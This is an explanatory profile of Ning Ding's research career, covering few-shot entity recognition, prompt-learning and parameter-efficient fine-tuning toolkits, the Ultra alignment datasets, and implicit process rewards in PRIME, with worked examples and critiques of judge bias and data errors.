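# Ning Ding: career and research on aligning language models and training them to reason

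## Who is Ning Ding, and what did he build before he turned to alignment?

Ning Ding is a computer scientist and an assistant professor in the Department of Electronic Engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies how to keep training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after they have learned to predict text. His best-known work provides data and methods for alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend, and for teaching models to reason through math and programming problems. He came to both from earlier research on adapting general language models to narrow tasks, such as picking out the names in a sentence.

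A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict missing or next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job or style of answering. Nearly everything Ding has published is about fine-tuning.

### Education and posts

Ding received his PhD from Tsinghua University's Department of Computer Science and Technology in 2023. His student homepage lists Hai-Tao Zheng, of the university's graduate school in Shenzhen, as his main adviser and Zhiyuan Liu as his co-adviser. He then moved to the electronic engineering department as a postdoctoral researcher with Bowen Zhou, and he is now a tenure-track assistant professor there. On its official profile, Tsinghua credits him with the "Ultra" series of alignment datasets and with contributing to PRIME, a reinforcement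 learning method.

His honours include a Baidu PhD fellowship in 2021, the best demonstration paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2022, and Tsinghua's prize for outstanding doctoral dissertations in 2023. The China Association for Science and Technology also chose him for its young scientists scheme that year.

Ning Ding has more than 16,000 citations, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Ning Ding*, a profile on his research group's site. Several researchers share his name, and his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ning Ding 0002*, includes other people's papers. Some are on badminton videos, and another is W2S-AlignTree, an alignment paper that Xi'an Jiaotong University lists under one of its own professors, also named Ning Ding.

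### THUNLP and the people he publishes with

Liu belongs to THUNLP, Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Group, and Ding's early software and data all came out under its name. The group dates to the 1970s, when Changning Huang led its research on processing Chinese by computer, according to *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, a page on the site of WantWords, one of the group's tools. Its principal investigator is Maosong Sun, a professor of computer science. Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun* credits him with Jiuge, a 2015 system that writes classical Chinese poetry, and with the online course platform XuetangX. Liu received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2011 and, according to the university, works on natural language processing and large pretrained models.

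Four other names recur in the later papers. Ganqu Cui took a PhD at THUNLP under Liu and joined the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as a research scientist in July 2024, as Cui reports. Lifan Yuan also worked with Liu at THUNLP and has been a PhD student under Hao Peng at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since autumn 2024. Cui and Yuan share first authorship of UltraFeedback, and Ding is the third author. UltraFeedback is a collection of preference data, meaning sets of answers to the same prompt with scores or rankings that show which is better. Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers to guide its training.

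Cui and Yuan also share first authorship of PRIME, and Ding is the last author, a position that usually indicates the senior researcher. PRIME uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over the next token. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

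The other two collaborators work in electronic engineering. Bowen Zhou, Ding's postdoctoral supervisor, came to academia late. According to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, was then a senior vice president at the retailer JD.com, and founded the company Frontis.ai in December 2021. Since April 2024 he has also directed the Shanghai laboratory where Cui works. TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou* lists AI safety and alignment among his research areas, along with language models and AI for science.

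Kaiyan Zhang is a PhD student of Zhou's and chief technology officer of Frontis.AI. Zhang lists "alignment and collaboration" of language models as a main interest in *Kaiyan Zhang*. With Ding and Zhou, Zhang has worked on medical training data and on reinforcement learning without answer keys. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Kaiyan Zhang*, lists a 2026 paper by the three on AI agents that build machine learning models.

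Ding became known as a student for three works, all as first author. Each addresses how to adapt a pretrained model to a new task when labelled examples or computing power are scarce.

### Few-NERD: recognising names from a handful of examples

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, such as person, place or company. By 2021, a fine-tuned version of BERT, Google's pretrained model from 2018, did this well when it had thousands of labelled sentences to learn from. Specialised fields rarely have that many, because labelling requires people who know the subject. Researchers had therefore begun to study few-shot recognition, in which a system must learn a new type of name from a few examples. They tested their methods on cut-down versions of older datasets, most of which had between 4 and 18 broad types. Different teams cut the datasets down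 in different ways, so their scores weren't comparable.

In *Few-NERD*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a dataset specifically for the few-shot task. Ding is the first of three equal contributors, with Guangwei Xu of Alibaba and Yulin Chen of Tsinghua. The dataset holds 188,238 sentences from English Wikipedia, with about 4.6 million words and 491,700 named entities. Its 8 broad entity types (person, location, organisation, art, building, product, event and miscellaneous) divide into 66 fine ones. The team adapted this scheme from an earlier one and revised it after trial rounds of labelling. For instance, they added a type for scholars after the trials turned up many mathematicians, physicists and biologists who fit no existing type.

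Each label depends on context. In a sentence about the rock band Jesus Jones, "London" is the title of an album, so it is labelled as music rather than a place. Two of the 70 annotators labelled each paragraph independently, and an expert then decided the final labels. Agreement between annotators was 76% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

In a few-shot test described as "N-way K-shot", the tester picks N types that are new to the system and gives it K labelled examples of each, called the support set. The system must then label new sentences, called the query set. It is hard to supply exactly K examples of each type of named entity, because one sentence often contains several entities. Suppose a 5-way 5-shot test already has five examples of four types and four examples of the fifth. The next sentence would have to contain exactly one entity, and it would have to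 be of the fifth type. Ding and colleagues therefore let each type have between K and 2K examples.

They then divided the data in three ways:

- SUP is an ordinary supervised test. All 66 types appear in training, and a random 20% of the sentences serve as the test.
- INTER keeps the fine types in training and testing apart but lets them share broad types. A system might train on some kinds of organisation and face other kinds in the test.
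- INTRA separates the broad types as well. Training covers people, art, products and miscellaneous names; the test consists entirely of organisations and locations.

A BERT tagger scored an F1 of 67.1 on the supervised split, compared with 91.3 on CoNLL'03, a standard newswire dataset with four types. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale to 100. For the few-shot splits, the team ran three existing methods on top of BERT. ProtoBERT averages the model's internal representations of the examples of each type into one "prototype" and gives each new word the type of the nearest prototype. NNShot instead gives it the type of the single nearest labelled word. StructShot adds a decoding step to NNShot that accounts for which labels tend to follow which. With ten new types to learn, the three methods scored as follows.

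| Split and examples per type | ProtoBERT | NNShot | StructShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA, 1–2 examples | 15.1 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| INTRA, 5–10 examples | 35.4 | 27.4 | 26.4 |
| INTER, 1–2 examples | 32.5 | 38.9 | 43.3 |
| INTER, 5–10 examples | 52.9 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Every method does far better on INTER than on INTRA, so knowledge of related types evidently helps a good deal. The paper's text calls ProtoBERT generally the better method, but in its results ProtoBERT wins with five to ten examples and loses with one or two. This is roughly what one would expect, since ProtoBERT averages its examples and an average of one or two is less reliable. Much of the difficulty lay in finding where a name starts and stops, because one wrong word makes the whole entity count as an error. When the models got the boundaries right, they assigned types fairly well.

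Few-NERD became a standard benchmark in its small field. *A Few-Shot Learning Focused Survey on Recent Named Entity Recognition and Relation* (2023) describes it as the first dataset released for the task and credits it with ending the inconsistent comparisons. Researchers tested new methods on it. *PromptNER* (2023), for example, compares its results on Few-NERD with those of the original baselines and several later systems. Those baselines combine a BERT-sized model with a special mechanism for learning from a few examples. That approach has since lost ground to large general models that take a description of the types, and perhaps some examples, in the prompt.

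### OpenPrompt: turning a task into a blank to fill

The usual way to fit a model like BERT to a classification task was to add a new output layer and train it from scratch to produce the labels, a task unlike anything in pretraining. Prompt-learning needs no new layer because it rewords the task as the one the model was pretrained on, predicting a word from its context.

In *OpenPrompt*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. A template adds text containing a blank to the sentence, in this case "It is ___" at the end. A verbalizer maps each label to a word in the model's vocabulary, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Given a sentence praising Albert Einstein's intellect, followed by "It is ___", the model computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary fills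 the blank. The verbalizer then uses only the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". If, for illustration, these were 0.20 and 0.01, the answer would be "positive". A label can also have several words, such as "good", "wonderful" and "great", in which case the verbalizer combines their scores.

This approach was attractive because it worked with very little data. In an earlier study on classifying entities, Ding and colleagues had found that a suitable template with no training examples could beat 32-shot fine-tuning. But results varied greatly with the wording of the template and the choice of label words. Researchers also mostly wrote their methods as patches on code meant for ordinary fine-tuning, which made them hard to read and sometimes hard to reproduce.

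OpenPrompt is a software toolkit that addresses this second problem. Ding is again the first of three equal contributors, with Shengding Hu and Weilin Zhao, and the other authors include Liu, Zheng and Sun. The toolkit separates the model, the template, the verbalizer and the training procedure, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. A technique designed for generating text can be tried on classification with little new code. OpenPrompt also handles tasks where small mistakes do real damage, such as tracking the blank's position after the text is split into tokens, or shortening the input rather than the template when a text is too long. Templates can use "soft" tokens instead of words. These are strings of numbers with no meaning in any language, which training adjusts until they work.

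The demonstration chairs of ACL 2022 chose OpenPrompt as best demo paper from the reviewers' nominations (ACL 2022, *Best Demo Paper Award*, 2022). Its technique was a leading approach only briefly. Chat models can take the question "is this review positive?" directly, so few users now need a verbalizer. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed that OpenPrompt's code had last changed more than a year earlier. The newest entry in the project's news list, from April 2023, is an invitation to build a chat model with UltraChat, the dataset of conversations with which Ding began to work on alignment.

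### Delta tuning: changing a small part of the model

OpenPrompt lets users freeze the model and train only the soft tokens. Full fine-tuning instead adjusts every parameter, or number that makes up the model, and produces a complete new copy for each task. Fifty tasks on a model of ten billion parameters would require fifty files of that size. Ding and eighteen co-authors gave the name "delta tuning" to methods that, like soft-token training, train only a small set of parameters and leave the rest unchanged. Their article, *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning of Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, with Ding as first author, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 and made the cover of the March issue.

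The article sorts the methods into three families. Addition-based methods insert small new components into the model and train only those. An adapter, for example, is a pair of narrow layers inserted after an existing one. Specification-based methods train only some of the existing parameters. BitFit, for example, trains the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Reparameterization-based methods keep the original weights and represent the change to them in a more compact form. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which expresses the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

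A worked case shows the size of the saving. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDelta*, apply LoRA to a BERT model in which one matrix measures 768 by 768 and so holds 589,824 weights. The two thin matrices measure 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, which comes to 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the original. Hu and colleagues also adopt a formula from earlier work that covers all three families. If *h* is the list of numbers that passes through some point in the network, then

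*h* ← *h* + *m*(*h*′)

where *m* is the small trainable module and *h*′ is its input, from the same point or another. For BitFit, *m* is just a constant vector. For LoRA it is *h*′ multiplied by the two thin matrices in turn.

The methods can be compared because they share a common form, and the *Nature Machine Intelligence* article tests representative ones on more than 100 language tasks. It also examines the effects of combining methods, how they perform as the model grows, and whether what a model learns for one task transfers to another. It cites earlier studies in which such methods did as well as full fine-tuning. It offers two theoretical explanations of why such a small change can be enough, one from optimisation and one from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal.

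OpenDelta is the companion software, with Hu as first author and Ding as second. Earlier libraries required a programmer to rewrite the code of each model before adding a module. OpenDelta wraps the chosen parts of a model after it is loaded into memory, so that data also passes through the new module. Moving from full fine-tuning to delta tuning takes as few as three extra lines of code. The user can save the trained module by itself and detach it later to get the original model back.

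This work has lasted best of the three early lines, though mostly under other names. Practitioners call it "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the term used in the article's own title, and LoRA has become a routine way to adapt large models on modest hardware. LoRA's users must choose the width of the two matrices in advance. In late 2023, Ding and colleagues published *Sparse Low-rank Adaptation of Pre-trained Language Models*, which describes a variant that starts with wider matrices and prunes them during training. They reported that it could beat other methods with 70% of the parameters and 70% of the training time.

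## How did his group make training data for alignment?

In early 2023, researchers could get a capable pretrained model, such as Meta's LLaMA, but not the data that had turned OpenAI's models into ChatGPT. Companies had users' conversations and could pay people to rate answers, while most university groups had neither the users nor the money. Ding and his colleagues had the companies' models produce the data instead. They published UltraChat, a set of conversations, in May 2023; UltraFeedback, a set of scored answers, that October; and UltraInteract, a set of attempts at reasoning problems, in April 2024.

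### UltraChat: a model on both sides of the conversation

UltraChat holds 1,468,352 English conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. Ding is the first author of the paper behind it, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which argued that a small, carefully prepared set of examples could produce a passable chatbot, but a better one would need more varied data.

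When the group asked ChatGPT to write a whole conversation at once, the result was fluent but uninformative, so they ran two copies, one as the user and one as the assistant. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's role if it saw only the conversation so far. The group therefore also gave it a personality to adopt and, for writing tasks, a reminder of the goal. Afterwards they removed excessive thanks and politeness.

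The opening line fixes what a conversation is about, so most of the effort went into varying the opening lines. They fall into three groups:

- **Questions about the world.** ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, 30 to 50 subtopics of each, ten questions on every subtopic and ten more based on each of those questions. The team added questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that appear most often in Wikipedia, and kept about 500,000 questions in all.
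- **Writing.** ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 kinds of text, then made about 80% of them more detailed.
- **Work on existing text.** ChatGPT wrote five instructions, such as to summarise or translate, for each of 10,000 passages from the web. That makes 50,000 opening lines, though the paper gives 500,000, so one of its figures is probably a slip.

To test the data, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters on it and called the result UltraLLaMA (UltraLM in later papers). ChatGPT graded its answers to more than 300 questions, most of them written by GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 10. UltraLLaMA averaged 9.02, compared with 8.96 for Vicuna, then the leading open chat model, and 9.12 for ChatGPT. The gap between UltraLLaMA and Vicuna is tiny. ChatGPT had also written the training conversations, so a model that had learned to sound like it may have had an advantage.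 On TruthfulQA, which has fixed answers and tests whether models accept common falsehoods, UltraLLaMA and Vicuna tied at 54%.

### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the judge

UltraChat gives a model answers to imitate but doesn't show that one answer is better than another. That takes preference data, and people had rated most of the open preference datasets by hand, which kept them small or narrow. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, replaced the human raters with GPT-4. They built the dataset in four steps:

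1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources, including 10,000 from UltraChat and 20,000 from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.
2. For each prompt they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to small open models, and had each write an answer. The pool held several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would not always go with good or bad answers. This produced 255,864 answers.
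3. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether it admits uncertainty) and helpfulness. It saw all four answers together, with a written description of what each score meant, and had to give reasons. Separately, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave an overall score out of 10.
4. They averaged each answer's four scores and paired answers to the same prompt. The higher-scoring answer in a pair is "chosen" and the other "rejected". The dataset yields 340,025 pairs.

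One prompt was a question about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B's answer a 3 for instruction-following and LLaMA2-70B's a 5. Suppose, for illustration, that Falcon's answer scored 4, 4 and 3 on truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and LLaMA2's scored 4, 4 and 5. The averages of the four scores would be 3.5 and 4.5, so LLaMA2's answer would be chosen and Falcon's rejected.

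Cui and colleagues used such pairs to train a reward model, UltraRM, from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

where *r* is the reward model's score, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *m* grows with the gap between GPT-4's scores. The loss is low when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a comfortable margin.

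They then tested UltraRM on four sets of answer pairs that people had ranked. Trained on UltraFeedback alone, it agreed with the human choice 66.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four sets. Another open model, OASST, beat this version on two of the three sets for which the paper gives OASST's results. Adding three other preference datasets to the training data raised UltraRM's average to 71.0%.

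UltraRM also improved the chat model. When UltraLM wrote 16 answers and UltraRM picked the best, GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer to an older OpenAI model's 91.5% of the time, up from 76.5%. The team then trained UltraLM by reinforcement learning with UltraRM's scores as the reward, which raised its average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%. Scores on question-answering and reading tests rose by only about one point, so the training changed the style of the answers much more than the model's knowledge.

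GPT-4 also judged the chat tests. As a check, three people compared the answers in a sample, and by majority vote the trained model won 64.3% of the time, close to GPT-4's 67.3% on the same sample. But people and GPT-4 disagreed widely on some sets of questions, and these differences cancel out in the averages. On the UltraChat questions, the model won 46.3% of the time according to people and 61.0% according to GPT-4. On the Evol-Instruct questions, it won 68.1% according to people and 57.1% according to GPT-4.

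### UltraInteract and Eurus: right and wrong attempts

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built UltraInteract in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. The dataset covers about 86,000 problems in math, programming and logic, all with known solutions, so the team didn't need GPT-4 to judge which attempt at a problem was better. They chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve. Ding is the fourth author and one of three corresponding authors, and dblp lists the paper under the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference.

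The team builds a "preference tree" for each problem. If the answer is 12, they first sample one attempt that gives 12 and another that gives, say, 15. These form a pair, and the tree continues only from the wrong attempt. A Python interpreter runs that attempt's code and shows that the result is incorrect, and GPT-4, which is given the reference solution, explains the mistake. The model then tries again, which yields a new pair of right and wrong attempts. A tree can have up to five turns, and the trees together hold about 220,000 pairs.

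Even GPT-4 almost never solved some of the problems. For those, the team gave the model the solution and had it use that to write a correct attempt, so some of the "correct" reasoning came from a model that had already been given the answer.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the correct attempts, along with general chat data that included UltraChat, and named the results Eurus-7B and Eurus-70B. (The name returns in a later model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME.) They then continued training on pairs from UltraInteract and UltraFeedback, using three methods of preference learning. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. KTO and NCA are alternatives. The scores for Eurus-7B, in percent, were:

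| Training | Average of 12 tests | LeetCode programming | Math over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.5 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| Then DPO | 44.5 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Then KTO | 48.8 | 18.9 | 43.6 |
| Then NCA | 48.1 | 14.4 | 38.7 |

DPO lowered the average, and training with it failed altogether on the 70B model. KTO and NCA raised the average, mostly by improving scores on math and multi-turn problems, though neither helped with LeetCode. With NCA, Eurus-70B averaged 59.0, above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 57.0 and below GPT-4's 74.8.

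The proposed explanation lies in what DPO measures. It gives an answer the reward

*r* = β log(π / π_ref)

where π is the answer's probability under the policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference model (a fixed copy from before this training) and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. With β set to 1, both rewards start at 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves them to −2 and −5, the loss falls to 0.05, which looks like progress. Yet the correct answer is now only about a seventh as likely as it was before.

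Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs. The rewards of correct answers fell below zero under DPO but rose under KTO and NCA. They reasoned that a drop matters little in conversation, where many replies are acceptable, but does more damage in math, where a problem has few right answers and many wrong ones. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation across three methods on one model. They also applied the idea to a new reward model, adding a term to its loss that pushes the scores of right answers up and those of wrong answers down. Without that term, its score on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, dropped from 87.0 to 77.5. So absolute scores matter for a reward model, which makes their explanation of DPO's results more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

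### Errors and biases in the judge's scores

UltraFeedback spread quickly, along with any faults in it. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis of the dataset, names Zephyr-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 among the chatbots trained on preference data of this kind. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, built the four-aspect scoring into its software. The ratings also appear as a measurement dataset in Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*. For biomedicine, *UltraMedical* (2024), from Ding's collaboration with Zhang and Zhou, scores answers on a five-point scale, with lower scores for vagueness or incorrect terminology.

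Users soon found mistakes in the data. When staff at Argilla sorted it by score, they noticed that some bad answers had the maximum overall score of 10 despite highly negative critiques. They reported the bug to the UltraFeedback team and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, according to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*. For their own model, Notus, they dropped the overall score and averaged the four aspect scores instead, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases.

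Notus otherwise followed the recipe for Zephyr-7B, which used the overall scores, so comparing the two models shows how much the change mattered. Argilla reported that Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, another chat test, while Zephyr scored 90.6% and 7.34. Either many of the swapped pairs were close calls or these tests are too coarse to detect the difference. The main version of UltraRM already used the averages, so faulty overall scores would not have affected it. Cui and colleagues also trained a version on the overall scores, and it did slightly worse. They attributed this to the benefits of detailed scoring, but errors like those Argilla found may have contributed.

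Argilla also passed on a warning from researchers at the Allen Institute that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA. Training a model on UltraFeedback therefore exposes it to part of that test, so its score there can't be trusted.

Bias is harder to fix than a wrong number. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can favour answers for their length, style or position. Their vitamin D example hints at this, since the two shortest answers got the two lowest scores, both for lack of detail. They counter with a case where UltraRM scored a shorter, correct answer higher than a longer, faulty one. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. By that measure, GPT-4 is as good a judge as another person. But a single judge's bias recurs throughout the dataset, whereas different people's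 biases partly cancel out when many of them rate answers.

The "chosen" answer in an UltraFeedback pair is the one that scored higher, and it may still be false or unsafe. Cui and colleagues did not set out to include conversations about safety, and they warned that models trained on the data could still produce toxic or unethical output. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with UltraFeedback's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while one trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. However, 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and many everyday prompts raise no safety question, so much of the safety model's disagreement could be noise.

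Tests by Yuan and colleagues are a stronger sign that UltraRM's training data lacked safety examples. UltraRM scored 45.8 on the safety part of RewardBench. Yuan and colleagues' own reward model scored 80.7 when its training included some 3,000 pairs from the UltraSafety dataset and 67.7 without them, so a modest amount of safety data evidently helped a lot.

### AIR: which choices matter

UltraFeedback combined many design choices, so its results could not show which of them helped. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the scoring, prompts and pairing one at a time. Ding is a middle author on *AIR*, and Cui, Liu and Sun also worked on both papers. The team had 17 open models write answers, had another open model score them from 0 to 9, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs.

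The simplest scoring method worked best. When the judge scored one answer at a time with a short instruction, the trained model averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks. Showing the judge two answers together lowered the average to 41.5, and adding explanations and detailed guidelines for each task lowered it to 40.3. This result is in tension with UltraFeedback's advice to score several answers together and in detail, but it does not directly refute that advice, because He and colleagues tested detailed guidelines only on pairs of answers and did not test the four separate aspects. Cui and colleagues also relied mainly on how well a reward model predicted human choices, whereas He and colleagues measured the finished chatbot's performance.

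Prompts worked best when different models' answers to them got similar scores, perhaps because the trained model then had to learn fine distinctions. The best pairs had a chosen answer that scored at least 8 and a rejected answer that scored 2 or 3 points lower. One answer came from the model in training and the other from a different model, and either could be the chosen one. When the chosen answer always came from another model, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9. Ding and his colleagues attribute this drop to DPO, which in that arrangement keeps lowering the probability of the model's own answers.

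The findings held when the team repeated key experiments with UltraFeedback's prompts and a different judge. Applying the findings together raised the benchmark average from 40.4 to 45.7 with 14,000 pairs, about 4% as many as UltraFeedback has.

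## How can a model be rewarded for each reasoning step without step labels?

UltraInteract shows which attempts at a problem are right, but its labels don't show which line of a wrong attempt went astray. Suppose pens cost $2 for a pack of three and a customer has a $1 voucher. Asked the price of 12 pens, a model answers in three steps:

1. Twelve pens make four packs.
2. Each pack costs $2.
3. The total is 4 × 2 + 1 = $9.

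The right answer is $7, because the voucher should come off the price. An outcome reward gives the whole answer one score. The wrong answer here gets 0, so training discourages all three steps, including the two sound ones. A process reward scores each step, so it can penalise only the third. An outcome reward can also give full marks to a model that reaches $7 through two mistakes that cancel out.

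Step labels take a lot of human work because someone has to judge every line. A common automatic method, used in Math-Shepherd, has a model finish each partial solution several times and labels the latest step by how many of those attempts reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight attempts per step, the model has to generate 80 extra answers per problem. The labels are also noisy. If one success is enough to count a step as good, a bad step can pass because of a lucky attempt. If the label is the share of successes, good steps in hard problems can get low labels because a weak model often fails to finish the solution correctly.

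### Reading step scores off a score for the whole answer

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, do without step labels by changing how a reward model computes its score. Lifan Yuan and Wendi Li contributed equally, and Ding and Cui are the corresponding authors. An ordinary reward model has an extra layer that outputs a number. Theirs is simply a language model, and it scores an answer *y* with the formula that DPO uses for its rewards:

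*r*(*y*) = β log (π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

The one difference is that π is now the reward model instead of the policy. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

*r*(*y*) = Σ β log (π(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens))

Each term in the sum is the implicit process reward of one token, and a step's reward is the total for its tokens. Suppose β is 0.05 and the two models give the steps of the pen solution these probabilities:

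| Step | Reward model | Reference model | Implicit process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four packs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035 |
| 2. $2 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 × log 1 = 0 |
| 3. 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 × log 0.25 ≈ −0.069 |

A step gets a positive reward if training on right and wrong answers has made it more likely than it was under the reference model, as one would expect of a step typical of right answers. The reward is zero if training left the step's probability unchanged and negative if training lowered it. A harmless phrase that is common in wrong answers would also get a negative reward, so the sign doesn't show whether a step's arithmetic is correct.

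The three rewards add up to about −0.035, which the function σ turns into a predicted probability of 0.49 that the answer is right. Because the answer is wrong, training lowers the total; it would raise the total if the answer were right. Training therefore needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, which a program can supply when the solution to a problem is known.

Yuan and Li's group also prove what the running total means. After *t* tokens it equals

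*q*ₜ = β log E[exp(*r*(*y*) / β)]

where E is an average over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. The proof is short. By definition, exp(*r*/β) is the ratio π/π_ref. Averaging that ratio over the reference model's continuations cancels π_ref, and the reward model's probabilities for those continuations add up to 1. Only the ratio for the tokens already written remains. The running total is thus a forecast of the final score, and a token's reward is the amount by which it changes the forecast.

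The result assumes only that the reward takes the form of this log ratio, so it covers DPO, KTO, NCA and ordinary right-or-wrong classification. But it also holds for two language models that can't do math. The running total predicts the reward model's own score, which may be wrong, so only experiments can show whether the step rewards identify real errors.

### The experiments on MATH

For training data, Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 math problems from UltraInteract and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each eight times. They tested the resulting reward models on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Three models of different strength wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers to each problem, and the reward model chose one, judging each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Averaged over all nine combinations, the chosen answers were right this often:

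| How the answer was chosen | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A single answer, no choice | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, rebuilt on the same data | 47.8 |
| Implicit rewards, right-or-wrong classification | 48.4 |
| Best existing open reward models | 49.1 |
| Implicit rewards, DPO | 50.4 |

The DPO version beat Math-Shepherd by a modest 2.6 points while needing far fewer resources to train. The abstract gives the reduction as "less than 1/38 of the training data", but the figure in the body of the paper is a ratio of computation. Collecting the step labels and training on them took Math-Shepherd 38.8 times as many operations as the classification version. A good part of the improvement over a single answer needed no reward training, because a Llama model without it was already fairly good at judging answers. The classification version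 did worse than taking the most common answer, though combining the two beat either alone.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not improve it. The paper reports averages of 49.3 without the labels and 49.2 with them, although the nine scores behind each figure average 50.4 and 50.1. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs came from the noisy sampling method and a better way of training on them might have helped.

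### PRIME: training the policy and its reward model together

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward than choosing among finished answers, because the policy changes in response to the reward. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used implicit rewards for reinforcement learning in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME). According to the project page (PRIME, 2025), the team released the models and data on 2 January 2025, a month before the paper. In March, veRL, an open library for reinforcement learning on language models, added the method.

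The team began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on 230,000 worked answers by a larger Llama model. Copies of the result served as the policy, the reward model and the reference model. PRIME then repeats six steps:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, four in the main experiment.
2. **Check.** A program marks each answer right or wrong, which gives its outcome reward.
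3. **Filter.** The team drops prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, their outcome rewards are the same and can't favour one over another.
4. **Score and update the reward model.** The reward model and reference model give every token its implicit reward. The reward model then trains on the same answers, using the right-or-wrong marks as labels.
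5. **Combine the rewards.** Each token gets an "advantage", a number for how much better it did than the alternatives.
6. **Update the policy.** Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move them.

The advantage has two parts. One is the answer's outcome reward minus the average for the other answers to the prompt. If the $9 answer is one of four and two of the others are right, this part is 0 − 2/3, or about −0.67, for every token in the answer. The other part is the sum of the implicit rewards from the current token to the end of the answer, after subtracting a baseline taken from the other answers. Leaving the baseline aside and treating each step as one token, the totals for the pen solution are −0.035, −0.069 and −0.069. The first step is also penalized for the later mistake, but less than the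 other two steps.

The final model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, averaged 43.9% on seven math and programming tests, compared with 28.8% for the fine-tuned starting model. The abstract reports this gain of 15.1 percentage points as "15.1%". On the five math tests, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME averaged 48.9%, compared with 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 43.3% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is Alibaba's own version of the same base model, fine-tuned on about ten times as many examples.

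Most of the 15.1 points can't be due to process rewards, since reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone also helps a great deal. The ablation separates the two. Cui and colleagues trained with and without the implicit rewards for 240 steps, using four standard algorithms that differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. The average scores on the seven tests were:

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
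|---|---|---|
| RLOO (used in the main experiment) | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

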